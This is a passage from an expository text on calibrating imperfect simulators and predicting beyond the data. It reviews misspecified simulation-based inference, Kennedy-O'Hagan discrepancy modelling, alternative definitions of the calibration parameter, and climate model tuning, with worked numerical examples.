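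The accuracy of the valve estimates is harder to explain. The data consist only of total production times, and an effective sample of about 5 has to determine 12 parameters. Parameters that the data barely constrain should stay near their prior means, which are 150 for the times between failures and 15 for the repair times, but most of the estimates are much closer to the true values than to these means. Perhaps the old-regime orders, despite their small weights, still contribute information about the 11 parameters that did not change. Repeating the experiment independently with different random samples would help to settle this.

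### Unfamiliar observations in simulation-based inference

Most current research on calibrating simulators without a usable likelihood is called simulation-based inference. A common method is neural posterior estimation. The analyst draws values of the parameters θ from the prior, runs the simulator with each, and trains a neural network on the resulting pairs to return a posterior for θ given an output. The trained network can process a real observation almost instantly. But it was trained only on simulated outputs, so its posterior may be confident and wrong if the real observation is unlike all of them. Work from 2025 and 2026 on misspecification mostly addresses this problem, and the methods differ mainly in the extra information they need.

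Some methods need real observations paired with their true parameters. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*, Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026) use a small set of these pairs to learn two corrections. One replaces a real observation with simulated outputs that could correspond to it, and the other moves the resulting posterior towards the true one. They criticise RoPE, an earlier method, for assuming that the simulated output contains all the information about θ that the real observation does, which can be false if the simulator ignores a parameter that affects the real system. RoPE also needs a batch of new observations at once, a requirement that Senouf and Wehenkel (2025) removed in *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*. In the assembly factory, the pairs would come from days when somebody timed both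 machines directly. If all those days had small orders, the timings would not show the slowdown.

Other methods use real observations whose parameters are unknown. Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, train networks to translate simulated outputs into realistic ones and back, while preserving enough information to recover the θ that produced each simulation. They then translate real observations into simulator-like ones and estimate θ from those. In one test, a pendulum loses energy to friction, which the simulator leaves out. The method's benefit became clearer as the gap between the simulator and the pendulum grew.

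In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) learn a distribution for the difference between real and simulated outputs. Both versions they test centre this distribution on the simulator's output. The method can therefore allow for larger errors, but it has no term for an error that always goes in one direction, such as a slowdown under overload. They note that an analyst could substitute another error model, and that even the best fit within a chosen family does not guarantee the right posterior coverage.

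*MA-SBI* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of new conditions more directly. Its method uses a text describing the regime, such as a public health bulletin, to predict how far the observation has shifted from what the simulator would produce, then subtracts this shift before estimating θ. On a model of how people make quick decisions, with the task instructions as the text, the method closed the whole gap to a posterior computed with the true shift, whereas RoPE closed 80 percent of it. RoPE did better on an epidemic model in which weekend cases appeared in Monday's figures. According to the paper's theory, the amount of information the text carries about the shift limits the possible improvement.

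In the factory, the text might be a note that the workshop was overloaded. The method would still have to learn from earlier overloaded days how such notes relate to production times. It learns from real observations matched with simulator runs under the same conditions, and the artificial data in the main benchmarks came already matched.

In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) instead accept that the simulator is wrong and construct confidence sets for the best-fitting parameter, without the smoothness conditions that the usual large-sample theory relies on. These sets do not make the best-fitting value suitable for mass production, because the authors' theory assumes that all the data come from one distribution.

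None of these methods uses a weight like w(x). They infer the θ that produced a real output, whereas the factory's managers know the future order sizes but have no production times for them. A network that corrects unfamiliar observations from the trial period may estimate the trial-period parameters very well and still predict mass production badly. Even within simulation-based inference, *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports a lack of methods that turn better predictions into better posteriors. Rosso and Mayo list robustness to misspecification among the field's open challenges.

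### Recent work aimed at new inputs

Research that does address new inputs comes mostly from neighbouring fields. Li and Xiong's calibration for high temperatures is one example, but it models the discrepancy instead of weighting the data. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study how to choose the inputs at which to collect data when the model is wrong. They split the error on the new inputs into three parts:

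- the misfit of the best available model,
- the squared distance between the fitted model and the best one,
- a cross term that is positive if the fitted model departs from the best one in the same direction as the best one departs from the truth.

The cross term vanishes when the simulator is a straight line, as in the cubic example. For a nonlinear simulator it can be positive or negative, and Tang and colleagues look for inputs that make it negative. Their selection rule also favours inputs that resemble the future ones and are informative about θ. In their experiments, this rule did better than rules that left out one or more of these criteria.

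They also prove an upper bound on the error, equal to the misfit multiplied by the largest importance weight, but it is too loose to predict the error. In the simplified factory with unlimited data, the bound is about 195,000 squared minutes, while the actual mean squared error of the unweighted fit in mass production is about 9,650. In the assembly factory, the importance weight w has no upper limit, so the bound is infinite.

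Choosing inputs would help the factory more directly than any reweighting, because the managers could schedule a few large orders during the trial. Such orders cost money if the factory is not ready for them. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, although they consider a system that itself changes over time. A retailer uses a simulator calibrated on past sales to decide how much each store should order. If a store sells out, the retailer does not learn whether a larger order would have sold too. Recalibrating on such data can leave the simulator wrong about large orders indefinitely.

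They compare four responses: keeping the old calibration, recalibrating on ordinary sales data, trying different orders at all stores, and running a temporary randomised experiment at a sample of stores. If nothing has changed since the calibration, none improves on the original policy. In a simulation of vending machines, no response gained more than a few percent when unsold stock was cheap. When unsold stock was expensive and demand shifted at only a few machines, ordinary recalibration did best if the sales data did not show the shift. Once the shift reached many machines, temporary experiments on a sample of machines did best in most of the simulated cases.

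## Modelling the simulator's error inside and outside the data

Weighting selects a better θ for the new inputs but leaves the simulator's errors in the predictions. An analyst can also estimate those errors and add them to the simulator's output. Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2001 paper introduced the standard way to do this, which writes each observation as

Yᵢ = r(Xᵢ, θ) + δ(Xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here δ(x) is the discrepancy and εᵢ is the noise. The original model also multiplies the simulator's output by an unknown constant, which is 1 in the calculations below. Ignoring the discrepancy biases the estimate of θ. It can also lead an analyst to wrongly reject a useful simulator, as *Discussion* in the documentation for the mogp-emulator software package points out.

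### A Gaussian process for the discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan did not assume a formula for δ. They gave it a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over functions. Under this prior, the values of the function at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The analyst specifies a mean, usually zero, and a covariance, for example

Cov(δ(x), δ(x′)) = τ² exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ).

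The constant τ is the typical size of the discrepancy, and ℓ is the distance over which it stays similar. This covariance produces continuous but jagged curves and keeps the calculations short. Analysts often prefer covariances that produce smooth curves. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives the possibility of smooth curves and the relatively light computation as reasons for using Gaussian processes.

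For a given θ, the residuals Yᵢ − r(Xᵢ, θ) are noisy observations of δ. The expected discrepancy at a new input x is then

k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (Y − r(θ)),

where Y − r(θ) lists the residuals, K contains the prior covariances of δ between the observed inputs, and k(x) contains those between x and each observed input. Far from the data, every entry of k(x) is close to zero. The expected discrepancy therefore returns to zero, its standard deviation returns to τ, and the prediction comes from the simulator alone. With the covariance above and precise data up to some limit, the expected discrepancy at a distance d beyond the limit is exp(−d/ℓ) times its value there. If ℓ is 4, 61 percent of it remains at a distance of 2 and 2 percent at a distance of 16.

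### Every θ can fit perfectly

For any θ, setting the discrepancy to δ(x) = R(x) − r(x, θ) makes the simulator plus the discrepancy equal to the real process at every input. Different values of θ, each with its own δ, therefore give the same distribution of data. Wong, Storlie and Lee (2015), in *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration*, use this argument to show that θ is not identifiable, so even unlimited data could not determine it. Dai and Chien (2018), in *Another Look at Statistical Calibration*, credit K. Beven and P. Diggle with noticing the problem first, in the published discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper.

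In O'Hagan's simple machine, the real output at effort x is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x) and the simulator's output is θx. The discrepancy, which is the real output minus the simulator's, is 0 at zero effort for every θ. At an effort of 4, it is −0.43 if θ is 0.65, 0.17 if θ is 0.5, and −5.83 if θ is 2. Each θ reproduces the machine exactly when combined with its own discrepancy function.

A Bayesian analysis still produces a posterior for θ, because the prior makes some discrepancies more probable than others. If τ is 0.3, a discrepancy of −5.83 is extremely improbable, so θ = 2 gets almost no probability. The data did not supply this information. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior for the discrepancy can affect the posterior for θ however much data the analyst collects.

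The data may not determine τ and ℓ well either. One test in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) gave the analysis the true discrepancy, leaving only the size and range of the process to estimate. Quite different pairs of values still fitted about equally well.

### The simple machine with a discrepancy term

O'Hagan added a discrepancy term, a zero-mean Gaussian process, to the analysis of the machine, using results from a longer study with J. Brynjarsdóttir, *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). Without this term, the posterior had narrowed onto a wrong rate of conversion. With it, the posterior was much broader and did not get worse with more data, but it still missed the true rate of 0.65.

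The term worked well within the range of the data. At an effort of 1.5, predictions were accurate and improved with more observations. At an effort of 6, more observations did not help, because they all came from efforts between 0 and 4. The prediction at 6 was still acceptable, but predictions got worse at higher efforts.

The limit of unlimited, noiseless data from efforts of 0 to 4 shows why. With the jagged process above, the prior density of a discrepancy function f is, informally, proportional to exp(−P(f)/2), where

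P(f) = (ℓ / 2τ²) [∫₀⁴ (f′(x)² + f(x)²/ℓ²) dx + (f(0)² + f(4)²)/ℓ].

Setting f(x) = R(x) − θx makes P a quadratic function of θ, so with a flat prior the posterior is normal. With τ = 0.3 and ℓ = 4, its mean is 0.545 and its standard deviation is 0.069. More data from this range could not narrow the posterior. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.41 to 0.68 and contains the true rate. With τ = 0.2, the interval would end at 0.64 and exclude the true rate. Changing ℓ can move the mean only between 0.542 and 0.566.

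With τ = 0.3 and ℓ = 4, the model gives these predictions:

| Effort | Real output | Expected output | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.91 | 0.91 | no width |
| **6** | 3.00 | 3.26 | 2.59 to 3.94 |
| **10** | 4.33 | 5.45 | 4.08 to 6.81 |
| **20** | 6.50 | 10.90 | 8.13 to 13.68 |

At an effort of 1.5, which is within the data, each value of θ is paired with a discrepancy that corrects the simulator's output, so uncertainty about θ does not affect the prediction. Beyond the data, the correction shrinks and uncertainty about θ widens the prediction interval. At an effort of 20, the real output is still far outside this wide interval.

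### What knowledge of the shape adds

Before seeing any data, an engineer may know that friction causes no loss at zero effort and that the loss grows as effort increases. O'Hagan expressed this as four conditions on the Gaussian process for the simulator's error, δ: δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0.

With unlimited data, these conditions are enough to identify the parameter. The slope of the real curve at zero effort is θ + δ′(0), so δ′(0) = 0 gives θ = 0.65 exactly. The condition at an effort of 0.5 is enough by itself to exclude the wrong estimates, because the real curve has a slope of 0.619 there and δ′(0.5) is negative only if θ is greater than 0.619. The condition δ′(0) = 0 also restates the physical definition of the parameter as the slope at zero effort. With limited data, the engineer has to estimate that slope from low efforts, where the output is small compared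 with the noise.

Knowing θ does not solve the problem of extrapolation. Suppose the engineer knows that θ is 0.65 and uses the jagged process for the discrepancy. Between efforts of 4 and 6, the process pulls the discrepancy back towards zero, from −0.43 to −0.26, while the real discrepancy more than doubles. The model therefore predicts an output of 3.64 at an effort of 6, with an interval from 3.17 to 4.10, which excludes the real output of 3.00. As with the simulator alone, the prediction was better when θ was wrong. A smoother process might continue the downward trend for a short distance before it also returned to zero.

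An engineer who knew that the loss grows roughly with the square of effort could scale the loss at 4 by (6/4)², which gives a loss of 0.98 and an output of 2.93. This prediction is close to 3.00 because the engineer knows something about how the error behaves beyond the data. O'Hagan calls the need for such knowledge "seriously challenging".

### Defining θ as a best fit

Another approach is to define θ so that it has only one possible value. In L2 calibration, the "true" θ is the value that minimises

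∫ (R(x) − r(x, θ))² dx

over the range of the inputs. This is the best-fitting parameter for inputs spread evenly over that range, and for the simple machine with efforts from 0 to 4 it is 0.566. In *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015), Tuo and Wu show that L2 calibration estimates this value with less variance than ordinary least squares, so an engineer needs fewer physical trials for the same precision.

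Wong and colleagues use a more general definition that weights the inputs by a distribution F, so the "true" parameter θ depends on F. They usually take F to be the distribution of the inputs in the data. They estimate θ by least squares and then fit a smooth curve to the residuals to estimate δ. They mention that an analyst who wants a different F can reweight the squared errors. If F is the distribution of future inputs, this is importance weighting.

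The orthogonal Gaussian process, which Matthew Plumlee proposed in 2017, obtains a similar definition by restricting the discrepancy. It permits only functions that satisfy

∫ δ(x) (∂r(x, θ)/∂θ) dx = 0.

This condition also holds at the minimum of the L2 distance, where its derivative with respect to θ is zero. In the simple machine, ∂r/∂θ is x, and the only θ that satisfies the condition is again 0.566. The method needs the simulator's gradient. *Calibration of inexact computer models with heteroscedastic errors* (2019) points out that a slow simulation usually can't supply it, so the analyst first has to build a fast statistical approximation, called an emulator.

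*Bayesian Projected Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) gives another way to estimate the L2 value. The analyst models the real response R itself with a Gaussian process, draws many curves from its posterior and finds the simulator setting θ whose output is closest to each curve. These values of θ form a posterior for the L2 value. In the paper's comparisons, the orthogonal method gave similar posteriors but took much longer to run.

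Dai and Chien choose the θ that leaves the simplest discrepancy, because a limited sample can estimate a simple function more accurately. They measure simplicity by a norm similar to the penalty P, which is smallest at θ = 0.545 for the machine. They aim to predict well, but they assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the data. The choice of θ may matter little within the data. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) finds that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method does not converge to the L2 value but can still predict the real response well.

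### A discrepancy that averages zero

A best fit suits a tuning parameter, but the people who calibrate a physical parameter usually want its true value. Yang Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, aim for that value by splitting the discrepancy into two parts:

δ(x, θ) = α(x) + β(x)(θ − θᵖ).

Here θᵖ is the physical value. The intrinsic discrepancy α(x) remains even when the simulator runs with θᵖ. The other part, which involves β, is the error from using a wrong θ. An analyst can learn β by running the simulator at many values of θ, but cannot tell from these runs how much of the error comes from α. In the simple machine, β is −x, so lowering θᵖ by 0.1 and adding 0.1x to α leaves the total error unchanged.

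The split becomes unique if the analyst fixes the average of α over efforts of 0 to 4 in advance, because the change just described would raise that average by 0.2. Yang Li and Xiong recommend an average of zero if the analyst has no better information. With several parameters, the analyst has to fix one average per parameter, each over a different region of the inputs.

For the simple machine, a zero average means that the real and simulated outputs have the same mean over the range, so

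θ = ∫₀⁴ R(x) dx / ∫₀⁴ x dx = 4.596 / 8 = 0.575.

This value is only slightly closer to 0.65 than the L2 value. The assumption is false for this machine because friction always reduces the output. The average discrepancy at the true rate is −0.151, and fixing the average at that number would give exactly 0.65. But the engineer would need to know the true rate to calculate that average. A guess of half the correct size would give 0.61.

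Yang Li and Xiong acknowledge this limit. They call the constraints that lead to the physical value "oracle" constraints and point out that different constraints define the parameter differently. In an experiment with a falling ball, they chose a positive constant because they knew that air resistance slows the ball, but such knowledge gives only the sign of the average, not its size.

They also suggest setting the average to zero only over a region where the simulator is more accurate. For efforts from 0 to 0.5, this gives θ = 0.639. This makes the estimate less precise, because only 10 of O'Hagan's 91 observations between efforts of 0.1 and 4 are below 0.5. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, dividing the total output of those 10 by their total effort would give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.27.

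The methods thus lead to different parameters for the same machine and the same unlimited data:

| Assumption about the discrepancy | Implied θ | Simulator alone at effort 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Smallest penalty P, with ℓ = 4** | 0.545 | 3.27 |
| **Smallest mean square, or orthogonal to the gradient** | 0.566 | 3.40 |
| **Zero average for efforts of 0 to 4** | 0.575 | 3.45 |
| **Zero average for efforts of 0 to 0.5** | 0.639 | 3.84 |
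| **Zero value and slope at zero effort** | 0.650 | 3.90 |

Each θ reproduces the data perfectly when combined with its own discrepancy, so only the assumption about the error identifies θ. The data from this range cannot test that assumption.

### A correction for nonlinear simulators

The split above assumes that the effect of a wrong θ is linear in θ, which is inaccurate for many simulators. In their 2026 paper on extrapolation, Jingyi Li and Xiong add a term ‖θ − θᵖ‖² ω(x, θ) to account for curvature. The function ω must also average to zero over the chosen regions so that it does not undo the identification.

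They tested this in the simulation where the best-fitting value stayed about 0.8 away from the true parameter of 2.5. The real discrepancy there did average zero. These were the root mean squared errors of three other methods:

| Method | 11 observations | 61 observations |
|---|---|---|
| **Kennedy and O'Hagan** | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| **Decomposition without curvature** | 0.062 | 0.028 |
| **Decomposition with curvature** | 0.010 | 0.011 |

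The errors in the last row are smaller than the observations alone can explain. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an unbiased estimate from the 11 observations would have a standard deviation of at least 0.051, even if the analyst knew the discrepancy exactly. The error also did not shrink with more data. The method must therefore have used other information, possibly the permitted range for θ. The true value is at the midpoint of that range in all the paper's simulations, so a method that ignored the data and always returned the midpoint would make no error.

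A test of the constraint supports the same conclusion. The true parameter value was 2, and the integral of α over the inputs was −11/30. Jingyi Li and Xiong replaced this integral value with constants between −1 and 1, and the estimates stayed close to 2. They interpret this as robustness, but their identification theorem implies that each constant corresponds to a different parameter value. With a constant of 0, for example, only 1.82 is consistent with the model, so an estimate that stays close to 2 is not being determined by the constraint that is supposed to identify it. Simulations with true values away from the midpoint would show whether the method is as accurate as it appears.

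### Mirrors above 400 degrees

The application to real data tests predictions, so it does not require knowing the true parameters. The multilayer mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography reflect less light after annealing (a heat treatment) at high temperatures. Experiments at these temperatures are expensive and can damage the samples. Jingyi Li and Xiong had 100 reflectance measurements, taken at temperatures from 250 to 500 degrees and with different annealing times. They fitted five methods to the measurements at up to 400 degrees and used them to predict the rest.

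Their simulator describes how the layers diffuse into one another. It has two unknown parameters, the strength of a boron nitride barrier layer and the sensitivity of diffusion to temperature. It leaves out local roughness, uneven layers and sudden structural changes as stress relaxes. In the new decomposition, they assumed that the intrinsic discrepancy averages zero over each of two temperature ranges, 250 to 375 degrees and 375 to 400 degrees.

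| Method | Root mean squared error above 400 degrees | Share of outcomes in the 90 percent intervals |
|---|---|---|
| **Decomposition with curvature** | 0.0109 | 100% |
| **Orthogonal Gaussian process** | 0.0232 | 60% |
| **Decomposition without curvature** | 0.0276 | 100% |
| **Kennedy and O'Hagan** | 0.0303 | 97.5% |
| **Projected calibration** | 0.1132 | 0% |

At 450 degrees and a mid-range annealing time, the simulator's output varies only from about 0.43 to 0.59 over all permitted parameter values, so an error of 0.11 is very large. An error of 0.011 is about 2 percent of the reflectance. The orthogonal and projected methods both gave concentrated posteriors for the parameters, so a narrow posterior did not indicate accuracy at high temperatures.

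Jingyi Li and Xiong suggest that projected calibration failed because it estimates the L2 value instead of the physical one. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the orthogonal method estimates a similar value and had the second-smallest error. Another possible cause is that projected calibration puts the Gaussian process on the reflectance itself. If the predictions came from that process, they would move towards its mean at high temperatures instead of returning to the simulator's output.

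The zero-average constraint also explains little of the improvement, since the decomposition without the curvature term was only slightly more accurate than Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. Most of the gain came with the curvature term, but the simulations used for that term leave doubt about where its information comes from. Predictions from the simulator with both parameters at the midpoints of their ranges would have shown how much the calibration contributed.

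The best method's intervals were probably too wide. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 40 measurements, and correct 90 percent intervals should contain about 36 of them. If the errors were independent, such intervals would contain all 40 only 1.5 percent of the time. But the errors are probably not independent, since neighbouring temperatures share the same discrepancy and all the predictions depend on one fit, so the single split at 400 degrees is closer to one trial of each method than to 40. The data came from a lithography company, and Jingyi Li and Xiong altered them before publication to protect confidential information. They do not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the methods would rank the same on the original measurements.

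### Where knowledge of the error can come from

If θ depends on an assumption about the error, the analyst needs evidence for that assumption from outside the calibration data. Goldstein and colleagues obtain part of it from the simulator itself. They call an error internal if experiments on the simulator can measure it, and external if they cannot. To assess the internal part, the analyst

1. changes features that the simulator normally holds fixed, such as constants, starting conditions or the accuracy of the equation solver, by amounts that seem realistic,
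2. runs the simulator with many such changes at the same settings,
3. records the average shift and the spread of the outputs, and
4. repeats this at other settings to see how the shift and the spread vary.

In the assembly factory example, an engineer could make the simulator's processing times longer whenever a queue forms and record how much the production time changes for orders of 90, 110 and 130 products. These runs don't require data from mass production, so they can cover conditions that have never occurred in the factory. They help only if somebody suspects that queues slow the work.

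The external part requires judgement. Goldstein and colleagues structure it by imagining a better simulator and asking how its behaviour would differ. They expect better modelling to change how fast the output responds to an input, not just to add an error unrelated to the input. This matters for extrapolation because uncertainty about a slope has a larger effect at larger inputs. If an engineer thinks the simple machine's slope could be wrong by 10 percent, the uncertainty is 0.39 at an effort of 6 and 1.3 at 20, whereas the uncertainty in the Gaussian process above never exceeds 0.3 for a given θ. Even 1.3 would be too small, because friction halves the output at an effort of 20.

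Additional measurements can replace some of this judgement. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) lists the use of several outputs or operating conditions as a way to separate θ from the discrepancy. For the simple machine, an engineer could measure the heat from friction to find how much work the machine loses at each effort. Adding this loss to the output would give the rate of 0.65 without any assumption about the average error. To predict the output at an effort of 20, the engineer would still need to know how much heat the machine produces at that effort.

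## Climate models tuned to past observations

Global climate models are used to predict the climate at higher greenhouse-gas levels, which nobody can test on the real planet in advance. A model divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and uses physical laws to calculate how air, water and heat move between them. It also contains parameters whose values these laws do not determine, and modellers adjust these until the simulated climate resembles the observed one.

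### What modellers adjust

Climate models typically use grid cells 25 to 300 kilometres wide (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017, *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*). Clouds and turbulence are much smaller, so models represent their average effect with approximate formulas called parameterizations. One of these includes a factor for the speed at which ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, fewer ice clouds remain, so the simulated planet absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Nobody can observe the single average speed that the formula needs for a whole grid cell, although the speeds of real crystals can be measured. Some modellers avoid the word "calibration" because their adjustments also compensate for flaws elsewhere in a model.

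Most modelling centres first tune their models to the planet's energy balance. The Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre (W/m²) from the sun and loses all but about 0.5 W/m², which warms the ocean. An error of 1 W/m² in this balance typically changes a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 W/m², so a 5 percent change in their effect is enough to remove such an error. Modellers mostly adjust cloud parameters, because the observed effect of clouds is uncertain by several W/m².

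Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres in 2014. Of these, 70 percent rated the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as a decisive tuning target, and 26 percent rated the average surface temperature as one. To adjust parameters in the combined atmosphere and ocean model, 74 percent used simulations of the climate of about 1850, and only 21 percent used simulations of the whole twentieth century. Much of the tuning therefore fits the average state of a nearly steady climate, but the models are used to predict how the climate changes. Two parameter settings can produce the same average state but different responses to greenhouse gases.

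No parameter setting matches all the observations. Peatier, Sanderson and Terray, in *Exploration of diverse solutions for the spatial calibration of imperfect climate models*, attribute this to errors in the models' structure and look for several plausible settings instead of a single best one. Hourdin and colleagues see a sign of structural error when the same parameter needs different values in different regions or climates. White's test applies the same idea by comparing fits with different weights.

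### Past warming as a target

The modelling centres disagreed about whether to tune to twentieth-century warming. In the survey, 35 percent rated it as a very important or decisive target, while 30 percent said they would not consider it at all during development. Even the second group can't be sure that they ignored it, because developers know how much the planet has warmed. A team may stop adjusting a parameter once the simulated warming looks right, or leave out a process that would make it look wrong.

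The wide spread in simulated warming is evidence against precise tuning across the field. In CMIP5, the fifth round of an international project that compares climate models, simulated warming between 1900 and 1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2016) cited this range in response to a claim that nearly every model was calibrated precisely to twentieth-century records. Precise tuning would have given a much narrower range. The spread doesn't exclude looser tuning, or precise tuning at a few centres.

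Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) documented one case in detail in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*. Their team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology had corrected programming errors in its atmosphere model. The corrected version had an equilibrium climate sensitivity (the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles) of about 7 °C, twice that of its predecessor, which had already warmed more than the real planet. The sensitivity was so high because low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, disappeared quickly as the simulated climate warmed.

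The team decided to reduce the sensitivity to about 3 °C. Measuring it in the full model takes weeks or months, because the simulated ocean has to settle first, so they used a shortcut:

1. Run the atmosphere model for ten years with observed sea-surface temperatures.
2. Run it again with the sea surface 4 °C warmer everywhere.
3. Divide the change in the energy balance by the warming. This gives the feedback, the extra heat that the planet loses for each degree of warming.
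4. Multiply the old model's known sensitivity by the ratio of the old feedback to the new one.

Both runs could be completed in one night. The most effective parameter was the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. Raising it could remove most of the increase in sensitivity. The team then had to find a compromise that also produced thick enough Arctic sea ice and enough rain on tropical land. The final model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C, and the average of 100 simulations closely followed the observed warming.

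Lowering the model's sensitivity by changing the mixing rate did not make other aspects of the model worse. The observed average climate had therefore hardly constrained the mixing rate, even though future warming depends strongly on it. Past warming did constrain the rate, but only through the rate's effect on the total feedback. Mauritsen and Roeckner set no targets for the individual cloud feedbacks and acknowledge that these may differ from independent estimates.

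Matching past warming can also require a parameter value that other observations contradict. Hourdin and colleagues describe a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory that warmed too little over the twentieth century because air pollution made its clouds too reflective. When its developers tested changes to the finished model, they got more realistic warming, but only by letting cloud droplets turn into rain at a smaller size than observations support.

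### The inputs that change

Three inputs matter most for the difference between past and future. Greenhouse gases have risen and will probably keep rising. Aerosols, small particles that come partly from industry, cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and changing clouds. According to Mauritsen and Roeckner, this cooling increased until the 1970s and has changed little since, and air-quality rules aim to reduce aerosol emissions. The third input is the pattern of sea-surface warming, which affects how much heat the planet loses. An atmosphere model run with prescribed ocean temperatures takes this pattern as an input, but a combined atmosphere and ocean model has to calculate it.

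Importance weighting cannot help when time is the input, because past and future do not overlap. Even when the inputs are greenhouse gas and aerosol levels, the future contains combinations that are not in the record, such as high greenhouse gas levels with little aerosol.

Whether past data are informative depends on what connects the past to the future. *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl 2013) illustrates this with straight lines that predict a quantity after some date. If each line also describes the period before that date, past data can favour one line over another. But if every future line is compatible with the same collection of pasts, all the lines give the past data the same probability, and the data favour none of them. Some climate scientists seem to take the second view. Stainforth and colleagues, whom Steele and Werndl quote, write that forecasts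 concern a "never before experienced state of the system". In a physics-based model, laws that hold in both periods, such as the conservation of energy, connect the past to the future. The connection is weaker for a cloud parameter that modellers chose because it reproduced one particular climate.

### Compensating errors

A one-line energy balance is enough to show how two models can agree about the past and disagree about the future:

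T = F / (λ + κ).

T is the global warming since pre-industrial times in °C. F is the radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance due to greenhouse gases, aerosols and other causes, in W/m². The feedback λ is the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming, and κ is the heat that the deep ocean takes up for each degree. (Climate scientists use λ for this quantity, which is unrelated to the weighting exponent λ.) After a very long time the ocean stops taking up heat, so the equilibrium climate sensitivity is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide divided by λ, and a small λ means a high sensitivity.

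Hourdin and colleagues give a range of 0.6 to 1.8 for λ in climate models and about 0.5 to 1.2 for κ. The total forcing in 2003 was around 1.7 W/m². Combining the extremes gives warming of 0.6 to 1.5 °C for the same forcing.

The forcing is uncertain too, mainly because of aerosols. Suppose greenhouse gases have contributed 3.3 W/m² so far, κ is 0.7, and the planet has warmed by 1.2 °C. For any aerosol forcing in a wide range, some value of λ reproduces this warming exactly. The table also shows future warming if greenhouse forcing is 7 W/m² and there are no aerosols. The numbers are illustrative, and the sensitivities assume that doubling carbon dioxide adds 4 W/m².

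| Aerosol forcing | Total past forcing | λ that fits 1.2 °C | Equilibrium sensitivity | Future warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−0.5** | 2.8 | 1.63 | 2.4 °C | 3.0 °C |
| **−1.0** | 2.3 | 1.22 | 3.3 °C | 3.7 °C |
| **−1.5** | 1.8 | 0.80 | 5.0 °C | 4.7 °C |

An overestimate of aerosol cooling can thus hide an overestimate of sensitivity as long as both greenhouse gases and aerosols are present, but the errors no longer cancel when the aerosols disappear. In this formula, future warming is past warming multiplied by the ratio of future to past forcing, 1.2 × 7 / F. A better estimate of the aerosol forcing would narrow the range, but a better estimate of κ would not, because λ would change to keep λ + κ the same.

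Errors can offset each other even when the model is correctly specified. One row of the table could be exactly right, but a single figure for past warming isn't enough to identify it. The factory that handled only orders for 100 products had the same problem, because a correct line and a wrong line fitted its records equally well.

Hourdin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jeffrey Kiehl, who found that in an older set of models, those with higher sensitivity tended to have smaller total forcing. The two partly compensated for each other, so the models' simulated past warming varied less than their sensitivities alone would suggest. The relation was less clear in CMIP5, and it has possible explanations other than tuning.

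### What the timing of the warming adds

The year-by-year record contains more information than the total warming, because greenhouse gases and aerosols did not increase in proportion to each other. Suppose, again for illustration, that by the mid-1970s greenhouse forcing had reached 1.5 W/m² and aerosol cooling had already reached its full strength. The model in the first row of the table would have warmed by about 0.4 °C by then. The model in the last row would not have warmed at all, so it would have to produce all of its 1.2 °C afterwards.

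Mauritsen and Roeckner made this comparison with a slightly more detailed model that has a surface layer and a deep-ocean layer. This two-layer model reproduced past temperatures well with the settings of their tuned model. When they raised its sensitivity to 7 °C by reducing λ from 1.65 to 0.85, it warmed about 0.5 °C more than the real planet did. The one-line formula gives a similar result. With their κ of 0.96, which is adjusted for the pattern of ocean warming, λ + κ falls from 2.61 to 1.81, so the warming rises by 44 percent.

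Strengthening the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² brought the overall warming back to the observed level. But the simulated temperatures were then too low from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Mauritsen and Roeckner mention several newer high-sensitivity models that behave the same way. They conclude that strong aerosol cooling alone can't easily reconcile a high sensitivity with the temperature record.

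The planet's rate of heat gain was less useful for telling the two settings apart. In 2011 it was 0.76 W/m² with the standard settings and 0.80 W/m² with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling. The observed estimate for 2005 to 2015 was 0.71 ± 0.10 W/m².

The comparison also doesn't rule out that a high-sensitivity model could match past warming with normal aerosol cooling if the pattern of ocean warming had held temperatures down. In the one-line formula, the adjusted κ would have to rise from 0.96 to 1.76 to offset the lower λ. Mauritsen and Roeckner name a stronger effect of ocean warming patterns as the remaining option that keeps the temperature history realistic.

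### A feedback that depends on where the ocean warms

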